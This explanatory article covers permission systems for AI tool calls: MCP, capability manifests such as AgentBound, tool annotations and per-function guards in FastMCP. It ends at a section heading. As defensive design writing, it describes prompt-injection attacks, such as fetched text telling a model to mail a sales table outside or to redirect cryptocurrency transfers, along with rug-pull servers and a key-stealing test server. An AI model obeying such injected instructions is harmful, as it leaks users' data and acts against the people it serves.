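# Permission Systems for AI Tool and Plugin Calls: Capability Declarations, Per-Function Checks and How They Fail

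## What happens in a tool call, and where it can be checked

A language model produces text, so to read a file, look something up in a database or send an email, it writes a request that ordinary software carries out. This request, known as a tool call, is a structured message that names one function and supplies its arguments. A permission system is the rules and code that decide which tool calls go ahead, and with whose access.

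The host is the program that runs the model and receives its tool calls, such as a chat application or a coding assistant. Functions usually come in packages called plugins, which run either inside the host or on a tool server, a separate program that offers functions to hosts and executes them.

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explains that plugins were needed because a model on its own can only "emit text", and another process has to act on that text. Twelve companies, including Slack and Expedia, wrote the first plugins. Each plugin came with a manifest, a short file describing it, and ChatGPT put documentation for the enabled plugins into the model's prompt. According to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and had until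 9 April to finish existing ones.

In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which hosts discover and call functions on tool servers. Before then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits in November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads measure use only loosely, because an automated build can fetch the same kit many times a day, but tool calls have grown too. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) from the Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed the protocol since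 December 2025.

Later papers also repeat the figure of 177,436 agent tools from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute of tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected the tools from public MCP servers on the code-hosting site GitHub and the server directory Smithery. The figure counts single functions, not plugins, and excludes tools that companies run privately. Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for 3,854 servers with a total of 42,498 tools. The estimated share of use going to "action" tools, which change something instead of reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Downloads don't show whether a model ever called a tool, but the shift still matters for permissions because a payment or a deletion is often harder to undo than a summary.

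### One call, step by step

Suppose a company installs a plugin for writing sales reports. The plugin has four functions, and at first nobody has restricted what any of them can access.

- `read_file` opens a file on the machine where the plugin runs. It can reach every file that the plugin's operating-system account can open, which may include stored passwords as well as the sales folder.
- `query_db` runs a database query under the plugin's own login. If that login can read the salary table, so can this function.
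- `fetch_url` retrieves a web page from any address the machine can reach, including the company's internal sites. It can also carry data out, because a web address can have text in it and whoever runs the site receives that text.
- `send_mail` sends a message from a company account to any address in the world.

Maya, a sales manager, asks the assistant to summarise March sales by region and mail the summary to Tom. Before the model can act on this, the host needs to know what functions exist. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the current rules for this step. The host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each function's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the function takes. The host places these in the model's context next to Maya's request.

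The model receives each function's description but not its code, so a function can do things the model doesn't expect. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seven-line `write_file` function. Its description mentions writing content to a file, but its code also reports the function's name and the size of the content to a metrics service before writing the file.

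For Maya's request the model picks `query_db` and writes out a call. The host turns it into a message along these lines, trimmed here to the essentials:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_db",
    "arguments": {
      "sql": "SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE month = '2026-03' GROUP BY region"
    }
  }
}
```

Nothing happens to the database until the host sends this message. As Adam and colleagues stress, the model "never directly calls any tools". An interpreter, which is a regular deterministic program inside the host, reads the model's output and contacts the tool server. The server runs `query_db`, which logs in to the database with the plugin's credential and retrieves the rows. The host then appends the rows to the model's context and runs the model again. This time the model might output a call to `read_file`, to fetch a report template,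 and on the next round a call to `send_mail`. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer for Maya instead of another call.

Errors take the same route. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts give a function's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This helps when a date is badly formatted, but it also means that a refusal may not stop the model, which can read it and try a different function.

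In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude from this division of labour that a model's choice to call a tool is a proposal, which software outside the model still has to authorise. They advise treating the model's output as one input to that decision.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and two meanings of "capability"

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that serve as standards for judging such decisions. Work on tool permissions relies especially on two of them.

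Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits damage, because an accident or error can affect only what the program can access. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Under least privilege, the sales plugin's database login would be able to read the sales tables and do nothing else.

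Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", so the second query needs a check as much as the first. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening handshake between host and server, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server can therefore no longer rely on anything it settled when the connection opened. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described the result as a shift of critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.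 One of those responsibilities is checking identifiers that the model passes from call to call, such as a shopping cart number. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that presenting a cart number doesn't show that an agent may use that cart, and that the server has to check ownership every time.

A third principle from the 1975 paper, fail-safe defaults, is that the system should refuse a request when no rule applies. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, a request for it fails and somebody complains, whereas a bad action left off a list of forbidden ones succeeds, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

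Many plugins fall short of least privilege because they use ambient authority, which is access that a program always holds and uses for every request, no matter who makes it. For example, if Maya and a summer intern both use the sales plugin, their queries reach the database under the same login, with the same rights. This can lead to a confused deputy, a program that is induced to use its own access for someone who lacks that access.

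One alternative to ambient authority is to send each request with a credential that covers only that request. Such a credential is called a capability, but the word also has a weaker meaning, which is a kind of access that a plugin asks for, such as "this plugin needs to send mail". A capability declaration in this weaker sense, usually part of the manifest, states the request and grants no access by itself. In the older sense, from the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder, a capability is "an unforgeable ticket", and presenting it proves that the holder may access the object it names. A capability token for the sales plugin might let whoever holds it send one message to Tom before six o'clock today.

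The Model Context Protocol specification adds to the confusion by using "capability" in two senses. It requires servers to declare a `tools` capability, which only announces that they have tools. Further down the same page, it warns developers that "a handle is a name, not a capability", where "capability" means a ticket that grants access.

### Six places where a call can be stopped

A tool call passes through several enforcement points, where software can stop it before it takes effect. Not every system has all six listed below. They differ mainly in what information is available when the decision is made, and the table shows this for the last call in Maya's task, which mails the summary to Tom.

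| Enforcement point | Available for the decision | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools shown to the model | The user's identity, the grant, the names of all functions | The arguments, since no call exists yet |
| The host's dispatcher, which passes calls on | Function name, full arguments, Maya's request and the conversation so far | What the function's code will really do |
| Gateway between hosts and tool servers | Caller's credential, function name, some or all arguments | The conversation that led to the call |
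| The function itself | Arguments, the plugin's own data, the caller's identity if the host passes it on | Calls to other plugins, Maya's original wording |
| The operating system around the function | The actual file path or network address, the account the program runs under | Which user or task is behind the access |
| The mail service or database behind it | The exact message or query, the credential, the records concerned | That a model wrote the request, and for what purpose |

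The grant in the first row is the access that the user or operator has given, which can be narrower than what the plugin declared. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server apply the grant at this earliest point by listing only the functions that the caller's scopes permit. (A scope is a named permission carried by an access token, such as "read" or "write".) Leaving `send_mail` off the list makes a call to it unlikely but still possible, because a model can pick up the function's name from other text, and a host that doesn't check names will forward the call.

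The dispatcher has the most context and is the natural place to involve a person. The specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a call, and that hosts display the arguments first so the user can spot data being sent out by accident. Adam and colleagues see two weaknesses in this: people tire of the prompts, and approving a shell command assumes that the user understands it.

Gateways suit organisations that want one set of rules for many hosts. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's set-up for automated workflows, where an allow-list at a gateway determines which tools an agent can see, the MCP server runs read-only, and write operations go through a separate job with its own permissions. How much a gateway can decide depends on how much of the call it reads. MCP lets a server mark arguments to be copied into the headers of the web request, where a proxy can use them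 without opening the body. The specification gives the example of a function that runs database queries, where the header carries the region but not the query. A gateway that reads only headers could restrict such calls to one region, but could not distinguish queries that read records from queries that delete them.

Checks inside the function can be far more specific, but checking the caller requires an authenticated identity, which the function often doesn't have. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a May 2026 measurement that found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which exposed tools without authentication. On those servers, a function like `query_db` could inspect the query but couldn't verify who sent it.

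The operating system can check what code does, whatever its description promised. The undisclosed metrics report in the `write_file` example would appear here as a network connection, which a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can touch, could block. But a tool server may handle requests from several users at once, each under a different policy, and Adam and colleagues conclude that a single sandbox around the whole server is too coarse to apply a separate policy to each request.

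The mail service or database comes last, and every route to its data passes through it, but it typically receives only a broad credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` encodes neither the recipient nor the task. Wei and Xiong trace one restriction down the chain. It starts as permission to send a particular summary to Alice, becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and ends as a check that the token is valid. Each step checks something, but none enforces the original restriction. Choosing where to check a call therefore involves a trade-off. Information about the call's purpose is best near the model, and information about its effect is best near the resource, so a rule that needs both has to carry information from one point to the other.

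### Why requests written by a model are hard to bound

The company could have written a script for Maya's report. Every month, it would run one query, fill in one template and mail one person. An administrator could read the script, list the access it needs and grant exactly that. According to Wei and Xiong, sixty years of access-control design has assumed cases like this, where code that the owner trusts fixes the possible requests in advance.

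A model composes its requests during the task, so the administrator has no list to read in advance. The same goal can also lead to different requests. Maya's summary could come from a query and some arithmetic on the company's own machine, or the model could send the records to an online analysis service with `fetch_url`. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive by Wei and Xiong's argument, because the first plan doesn't need to disclose anything. Maya's instruction doesn't specify which plan she would accept. Surapani and colleagues use a nearly identical example, "summarize and send the report", to argue that people state goals, while a permission check needs operations, recipients and time limits.

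Someone else may also shape the requests through prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model takes for an instruction. The loop makes this possible because results go into the same context as the user's words, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. If `fetch_url` returns a competitor's price list with a buried instruction to send the sales table to an outside address, the model's next call may send it. Before ChatGPT plugins launched, OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection. Within months, Simon Willison, who writes about language models, described a working attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a page fetched through one plugin set off a second plugin and exposed private data.

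Wei and Xiong classify prompt injection as an attack on the inputs of the permission check, and Surapani and colleagues classify it as a way of bypassing authorisation. These classifications seem more useful here than the common view of prompt injection as a model fault to be trained away, because they identify which evidence a designer should distrust. A dispatcher that approves `send_mail` because the conversation appears to call for it is relying on a conversation that the attacker helped to write. A sentence on a web page cannot change the database login or the list of approved recipients. Wei and Xiong also claim that authorisation must control agents, rather than model alignment alone. They support this with a formal model but have not measured it in deployment, so it is better read as a design argument than as a finding.

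Better training can make successful injections rarer, but it doesn't give an administrator a limit to rely on. A check outside the model can, though the limit is only as tight as the grant. For example, an injected instruction might get the model to send a copy of an email to Bob. The host will refuse the call if the grant for `send_mail` allows only Tom and the check reads the recipient field, but will let it through if the grant also allows Bob.

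## Declaring what a plugin may access

Without a capability declaration, a company can either install the sales plugin with access to everything the plugin's operating-system account can reach or leave it out. A declaration states what the plugin may access, so the company can approve narrower access before anyone runs it.

MCP doesn't require such a list. A tool server on a user's machine usually starts as a subprocess of the host and inherits the host's access to files, passwords and the network. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a manifest for MCP tool servers and software to enforce it. The design is modeled on Android, where every app includes a file listing the permissions it requests.

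### AgentBound's vocabulary

An AgentBound manifest is a JSON file with a short English description of the server and a list of permissions. The permissions come from a fixed vocabulary, which the researchers derived from Android permissions and macOS privacy controls. The table groups the main entries by category.

| Category | Access it includes |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | Reading, writing and deleting files |
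| System | Reading environment variables, creating processes, running commands |
| Network | Outgoing connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Others | Location, notifications, reading and writing the clipboard |

Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often hold passwords and access keys.

To check whether AgentBound's vocabulary was missing anything, Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers twice, once with AgentBound's permissions and once with Android's full list. The Android run turned up a few extra permissions, such as reading text messages, each on fewer than 2% of servers. These were false positives, because the servers controlled a phone through a developer tool, which AgentBound already covers with its permission for running commands. The comparison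 suggests that AgentBound covers devices and files well, but it couldn't reveal gaps that both vocabularies share, such as the lack of an entry for reading one database table or for emailing people outside the company.

### From a general entry to one directory

A manifest for the sales plugin could look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Builds sales reports from the sales database and mails them.",
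  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

The first entry is for `read_file`, which opens report templates. The second lets the plugin read its passwords for the database and mail server. The other three functions all depend on the third entry, because this vocabulary counts connecting to a database on another machine, a website or a mail server as an outgoing connection.

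When the host first starts the server, AgentBound requires someone to make each general entry specific in a consent dialog. For `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, the person chooses a directory, such as `/reports/templates`, and confirms that access is read-only. For `mcp.ac.network.client`, the person specifies the addresses the plugin may contact. If an address never changes, developers can put it in the manifest in advance, so the user only has to import it. Permissions that vary from run to run need new consent each time. If the host requests something outside the manifest, such as write access to the template directory, AgentBound aborts.

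It then starts the server inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network. The container begins with no privileges, and each concrete permission opens one part of it:

- For files, a mount makes the chosen directory visible inside the container. `read_file` can't open the payroll folder, because inside the container no payroll folder exists.
- For environment variables, AgentBound passes in only the approved ones.
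- For the network, it looks up the numerical address of each approved host and adds it to the container's firewall, using the Linux tool iptables. The firewall blocks all other traffic.

None of this requires changes to the server's code. The network restriction is the loosest of the three. AgentBound installs the server's package before it closes the firewall, so code that runs during installation still has an open connection. The user also approves a URL, but the firewall filters by IP address. Unrelated websites often share an address through a hosting company, so approving one competitor's price page could make other sites reachable.

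Cameras and microphones are harder to restrict because a container can only attach the whole device. The researchers implemented fine-grained control for files, environment variables and network connections, which are also the resources most servers request.

### How accurate the generated manifests were

Few developers will write a manifest for a system that nobody uses yet, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator that drafts one from a server's code and documentation. GPT-5 mini writes five drafts, each with a reason for every permission, and GPT-5 merges them into one. They ran the generator on the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the directory PulseMCP, except for four whose code they couldn't obtain or use. Permission for outgoing connections appeared in 83.1% of the manifests, for environment variables in 79.6%, for reading files in 74.1% and for writing files in 49.3%.

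The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers as GitHub issues and asked whether each was correct and complete. By the paper's percentages, 71 developers never replied. Of the 25 who did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, appears to be 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts, so it reflects the views of fewer than a quarter of the developers contacted. The developers who replied may also not be typical.

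The paper reports 100% recall because no developer pointed out a missing permission, but a manual check found some. Two of the researchers spent eight hours each writing manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, then compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries (17 per manifest), or 96.5%, though many of these were easy because hardly any server needs Bluetooth or a speaker. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 mismatched entries, the generator had left out a permission that the researcher had included.

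As with fail-safe defaults, a missing permission is a safer error than a surplus one because somebody is more likely to notice it. People who know the code can best catch surplus permissions. One developer pointed out that a server used only web interfaces and did not need to read local files. Another wanted the server to have access only to the environment variables it uses, a restriction that AgentBound leaves to the consent step.

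### Tests with malicious servers

The researchers first wrote a server that steals an SSH private key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. When run normally, the server read the key and sent it out. When they blocked the network, it could still read the key but not send it. When they also restricted file access, it couldn't read the key.

They then ran 14 attacks from two public collections, four on modified versions of real servers and ten from a security challenge.

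| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Google Maps server contacts an attacker's address instead of Google's | Stopped |
| Weather server changes its destination address while running | Stopped |
| Time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | Succeeded |
| WeChat server accepts arguments that alter its database queries (SQL injection) | Succeeded |
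| Challenges 1 and 6: prompt injection aimed only at the model | Succeeded |
| Challenge 3: prompt injection that reaches for system resources | Stopped |
| Challenges 2 and 5: malicious instructions in tool descriptions | Stopped |
| Challenge 4: a description that turns malicious after approval | Stopped |
| Challenge 7: a flaw in the server that involves no system resources | Succeeded |
| Challenges 8 and 9: flaws that need file or shell access | Stopped |
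| Challenge 10: several attacks combined | Partly stopped |

AgentBound stopped eight attacks and part of a ninth. The five that succeeded either stayed within the declared permissions or never touched system resources, and the researchers say AgentBound cannot prevent such misuse. For example, an injected instruction could make the sales plugin mail the March figures to a competitor. The plugin would use the approved mail server and password, so the container would not block the email.

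The tests also assume that someone has chosen the permissions well. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten challenge servers by hand during testing, and one tester approved the concrete permissions. This is a fair way to test the container, but it doesn't show whether Maya would choose `/reports/templates` or just approve her whole home directory. The protection depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in Docker can get past it.

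The added delay is unlikely to deter anyone. Common operations, such as reading a file or fetching a page, took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer, but this usually happens only once per session.

A more serious obstacle is that a container on Maya's machine can only confine a server that runs there. Afsar (2026) counted the servers in the official MCP registry for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* and found that 49.7% were remote-only in August, up from 42.6% in July, while 43.6% could only be installed locally. The user of a remote server can limit what the host sends it, but only the operator can enforce a manifest on what the server does after receiving it.

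### MCP's tool annotations

MCP has had a lighter form of declaration since March 2025. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each function, and the protocol assumes the worst about any it leaves out:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the function changes nothing (assumed false).
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something and don't merely add to what is there (assumed true).
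- `idempotentHint` means that a host can safely repeat the call with the same arguments (assumed false).
- `openWorldHint` means that it deals with outside parties, such as websites (assumed true).

A host might let read-only functions run immediately and ask the user before running destructive ones. But the server writes its own annotations and can label a function that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

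According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give them. The post distinguishes hints from contracts, and recommends that the authorisation layer or the runtime provide any guarantee that would otherwise depend on an annotation being true. Basing rules on annotations is reasonable for a company that runs its own internal tool servers, but not for someone who has just installed an unknown server.

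Even honest annotations can mislead. `fetch_url` changes nothing, so its author could label it read-only, but it can still carry data out. `send_mail` deletes nothing, and the blog post advises authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive, so its author could label it non-destructive. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts sending a message as destructive because the sender can't take it back.

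Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the registry and could start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, and on each server, either all of the tools had them or none did. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers are likely to overstate how common annotations are.

Few hosts use them either. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, and only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, used this range of hints to decide by default whether to ask the user. Microsoft's editor VS Code didn't ask the user about tools marked read-only. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41.

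The same researchers estimated what would happen if every host used the hints. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 host applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool could run without enforced human approval. If hosts asked about every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose annotations declare them harmless. Across all 41 hosts, the share rises to at least 10.6% once it includes destructive tools that the automated search had failed to flag. Some of these labels may reflect honest disagreements like the one over `send_mail`. Most of the improvement would come from the pessimistic defaults, which don't require anyone to trust a server's label. Users would also be interrupted much more often. Among tools that the search had flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs in which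 the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Tool descriptions are also declarations, though informal ones, and the model relies on them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether descriptions matched code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, and found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools.

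Under their definition, a tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the described one or if it has effects that the description leaves out. They write the second condition as Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim, meaning that the set of actual effects is not contained in the set of claimed effects. A description can therefore list an effect that never happens without making the tool inconsistent under this condition. The same test would suit a manifest, where the concern is access beyond what the author declared.

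Most of the mismatches behind the 9.93% figure concerned function, and typically the description promised something the code couldn't do. Such a mismatch can waste calls and mislead the model about which tool to choose, but it is a different problem from an undeclared effect, like the metrics report hidden in the `write_file` example. The figure is therefore not the share of tools with concealed effects.

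### Tool lists in agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a model, often with scripts to run. Its main file can include a list of tools. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list pre-approves tools but doesn't limit the agent to them, even though it looks much like a permission manifest. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and every other tool remains callable. If a sales-report skill lists only `read_file`, the agent can read files without asking the user, and it can still call `send_mail`.

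Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, 770 listed any tools. Of those, 59% listed less than the researchers' analysis found the skill could do (31% on one marketplace and 88% on the other). The vocabulary for listing tools also has no terms for access to credentials or environment variables.

Earlier studies found that developers of Android apps and browser extensions made the opposite error, requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request extra ones, whereas a skill works just as well if its developer leaves a tool off the list. The 59% shouldn't be taken as a measure of dishonesty, since the format never required a complete list. The comparison also relies on a language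 model's reading of each skill's files. Still, a company would be wrong to treat the list as a limit on what a skill can do.

### Who should write the declaration

A plugin's developer knows its code best but has little reason to keep the access request small, while the company installing it knows which access is acceptable but seldom reads the code. In AgentBound, the developer lists the kinds of access the plugin needs, and the company chooses the directories and addresses. AgentBound's generator uses a model to draft the list, which the developer then checks.

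Models are unreliable at declaring permissions when nobody checks their work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites two studies on this. In AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues, coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't. In ClawArena-Team, models that delegated work to other agents tended to give them too much access to the workspace. AgentBound's generator mostly left out needed permissions, perhaps because its instructions asked for the minimal set.

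A fixed list also cannot suit every task. *SkillScope* (2026) describes how the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. Maya's report needs `send_mail`, but the same manifest still lets the plugin send mail when she only asks for the March total. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) avoids a fixed list by having a model derive the permissions for each task from the user's request.

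### When a plugin changes after approval

A user approves one version of a plugin, but its contents can later change while its name stays the same. An attacker can exploit this with a rug pull, which means running a harmless server until people trust it and then making it malicious. Ordinary updates can cause a milder form of the problem, because the code that runs may no longer be what the user approved.

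*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the wording or destination changed. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. An installed client then connects to the new host, and the protocol gives no notice of the change. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

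These figures probably understate how much tool behavior changes, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. If `read_file` gained the ability to delete files, its registry entry could stay the same.

Afsar cites a lower rate from Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. Kraishan's result is closer to Bharti's than it seems, because Kraishan's percentages cover only servers with several versions. Of all servers in the registry, about 15% had changed their descriptions, over a period of up to eleven months.

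Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host and a digest of its package (a fingerprint of the exact code) at first use, and alert the user if either changes. The registry should keep versions of tool definitions, and a move to a new host should require new consent. Asking for consent after every change would be impractical, since the median gap between changed versions was one day.

With a manifest, the host can follow a less intrusive rule and ask again only when a new version requests more access. If an update to the sales plugin added `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`, the administrator would be asked to approve it, while a bug fix that needed no new permissions would install without a prompt. The host has to keep its own record of what the user approved, because AgentBound's manifest is meant to travel with the server and whoever controls the update can rewrite it. The rule misses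 any update that abuses existing access. A new version of `send_mail` that secretly copied every message to its developer might need no additional permission.

### How detailed the vocabulary should be

Because 83.1% of servers request `mcp.ac.network.client`, the permission does little to help a reviewer tell one server from another. AgentBound compensates by having the user specify the allowed hosts at the consent step. But the list applies to the whole server, so a host approved for `send_mail` is also open to `fetch_url`.

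*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a more detailed vocabulary for agent skill manifests, in which each entry allows an action, denies it or requires confirmation. An entry can also carry conditions, such as permitted path prefixes or forbidden command patterns. A path condition could limit the sales plugin to one folder before anyone sees a consent dialog. But the added detail makes a manifest harder to write correctly and gives reviewers more to read, and Li and colleagues note that users already accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

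The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) face the same choice over annotations, between a few well-defined hints and a richer vocabulary. By March 2026 they had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features, including ones for secrets and for unsafe output. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of one proposal because it wasn't clear what a client would do differently with the information. MCP's interest group on annotations still lists the choice as an open question.

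Hefner's objection is also a useful test for manifests. An entry for reading one directory passes because a container can mount only that directory. An entry that allowed mail only to colleagues would be just as easy for Maya to understand, but AgentBound's firewall couldn't enforce it because messages to Tom and to a competitor leave through the same mail server.

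## Checks attached to individual functions, and how they get missed

A manifest covers a whole plugin, so it can't let an intern run `query_db` while reserving `send_mail` for Maya. A function check can make this distinction because it belongs to one function and has access to the caller's identity when it runs. Developers usually attach the check with a decorator, a marker on the line above the function.

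### Registering a function and guarding it

Decorators do two jobs for tools. The first is registration, which puts a function on the list that the model receives. In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents, a C# developer registers a function by writing `[KernelFunction]` above it. In FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, the developer writes `@mcp.tool`. In both cases, that one line is enough to let a model call the function, because the framework builds a schema from the function's name and parameters.

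The second job is guarding. A guard runs before the function and decides whether this caller may use it. FastMCP has accepted guards inside the registration marker since version 3.0.0, which came out in February 2026. An example in FastMCP's *authorization* reference is `@mcp.tool(auth=require_scopes("write"))`, which registers a tool and restricts it to callers whose access token carries the scope `write`. Two functions of the sales plugin might look like this:

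```python
@mcp.tool
def read_file(path): ...

@mcp.tool(auth=require_scopes("write"))
def send_mail(to, subject, body): ...
```

A developer who forgets `@mcp.tool` finds out on the first try because the model can't see the function, but may never notice a missing `auth` because the function still works for everyone. In the example, any caller with a valid token can run `read_file`, and a colleague reviewing the code can't tell whether the author intended that.

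### One guarded call, step by step

Guards in FastMCP are ordinary functions that return true or false. Much simplified, the guard on `send_mail` and the code that runs it amount to this:

```python
def require_scopes(*needed):
    def check(token, tool):
        return token is not None and set(needed) <= set(token.scopes)
    return check

def handle_call(name, arguments, token):
    tool = registry.get(name)
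    if tool is None:
        return error("not found")
    for check in tool.checks:
        if not check(token, tool):
            return error("not found")
    return tool.run(arguments)
```

The caller's identity comes from an access token. Maya signs in through OAuth, a standard way of issuing these tokens, and her host attaches her token to each web request. On a server with sign-in configured, FastMCP rejects any request without a valid token before running any guards, so the guards only have to tell one signed-in user from another.

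Each guard then receives the token and a description of the tool, but not the arguments, so it can't distinguish a message to Tom from one to a competitor. Making that distinction requires a different kind of rule.

A guard passes when *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of scopes the function requires and *S* is the set in the token. Suppose Maya's token carries `read` and `write` and the intern's carries only `read`. The guard on `send_mail` requires `write`, so Maya's call runs and the intern's doesn't. When a function has several guards, all of them must pass.

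Under that last rule, a call to a function with no guards goes through, because "every check passed" is true of an empty list. FastMCP blocks one version of this mistake. Its `require_roles` guard, which checks job roles instead of scopes, raises an error if the developer lists no roles, because FastMCP's developers consider an empty list "more likely a mistake than an intent".

What the intern's host gets back depends on where the refusal happened:

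- A guard on the function produces a "not found" error, as if `send_mail` didn't exist.
- A server-wide filter, which FastMCP calls `AuthMiddleware`, produces an explicit authorization error. If the only problem is a missing scope, the error names it.
- A token that lacks a scope the whole server requires produces an HTTP 403, the standard web code for a forbidden request.

When a server refuses a call to an individual tool, it reports the refusal in a response with HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. Monitoring that counts only HTTP error codes will miss all of these refusals.

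A "not found" error reveals nothing about the tools a caller can't use, but the user doesn't learn which permission to request. An error that names the missing scope, such as `write`, lets the agent request it and retry, but it also reveals something about the tool. FastMCP lists all the missing scopes together, so one new sign-in is usually enough. But it lists none if some other check refused the call, such as a rule about which company the caller belongs to, because naming them would disclose details of a tool the caller couldn't reach anyway.

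These checks all require a token. Hosts usually communicate with locally installed plugins over STDIO, the standard input and output of a subprocess, where OAuth doesn't apply and FastMCP skips every guard. This is reasonable if the guards only need to tell users apart, since whoever started the process already has its access. But a developer who tries out the plugin over STDIO never exercises the guards, and a local installation of the sales plugin runs `send_mail` for any caller, whatever its decorator requires.

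### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A server can check permissions when it lists its tools and again when a call arrives. The first check can hide a tool from the list, but a host can still forward a call to it, so only the check at call time blocks the call.

FastMCP runs both checks from one declaration. FastMCP's TypeScript documentation gives this as a reason to put the check on the tool and not "buried inside the handler", meaning the function's own code. The framework can run a declared check against the caller's token while it builds the list of tools, but a check inside the function runs only when somebody calls the function.

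Lists also go out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) has a server attach a lifetime to its tool list and lets a host reuse the list until it expires. Suppose Maya's host fetches a list with a five-minute lifetime at 10:00, and a minute later the company tightens the guard on `send_mail` so that she no longer passes. Unless the server sends a notice that the list has changed, her model may keep proposing the tool until 10:05, and only the call-time check will reflect the new rule.

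Some servers deliberately list tools that the user isn't yet allowed to call. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication* describes servers that let its assistant Claude connect and list tools before the user signs in. The user can browse a shop's product catalogue immediately, and Claude shows a sign-in prompt only when it calls a protected tool, such as one for order history. The list doesn't restrict access, so access control depends entirely on the check at call time.

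### Central filters and checks in the function body

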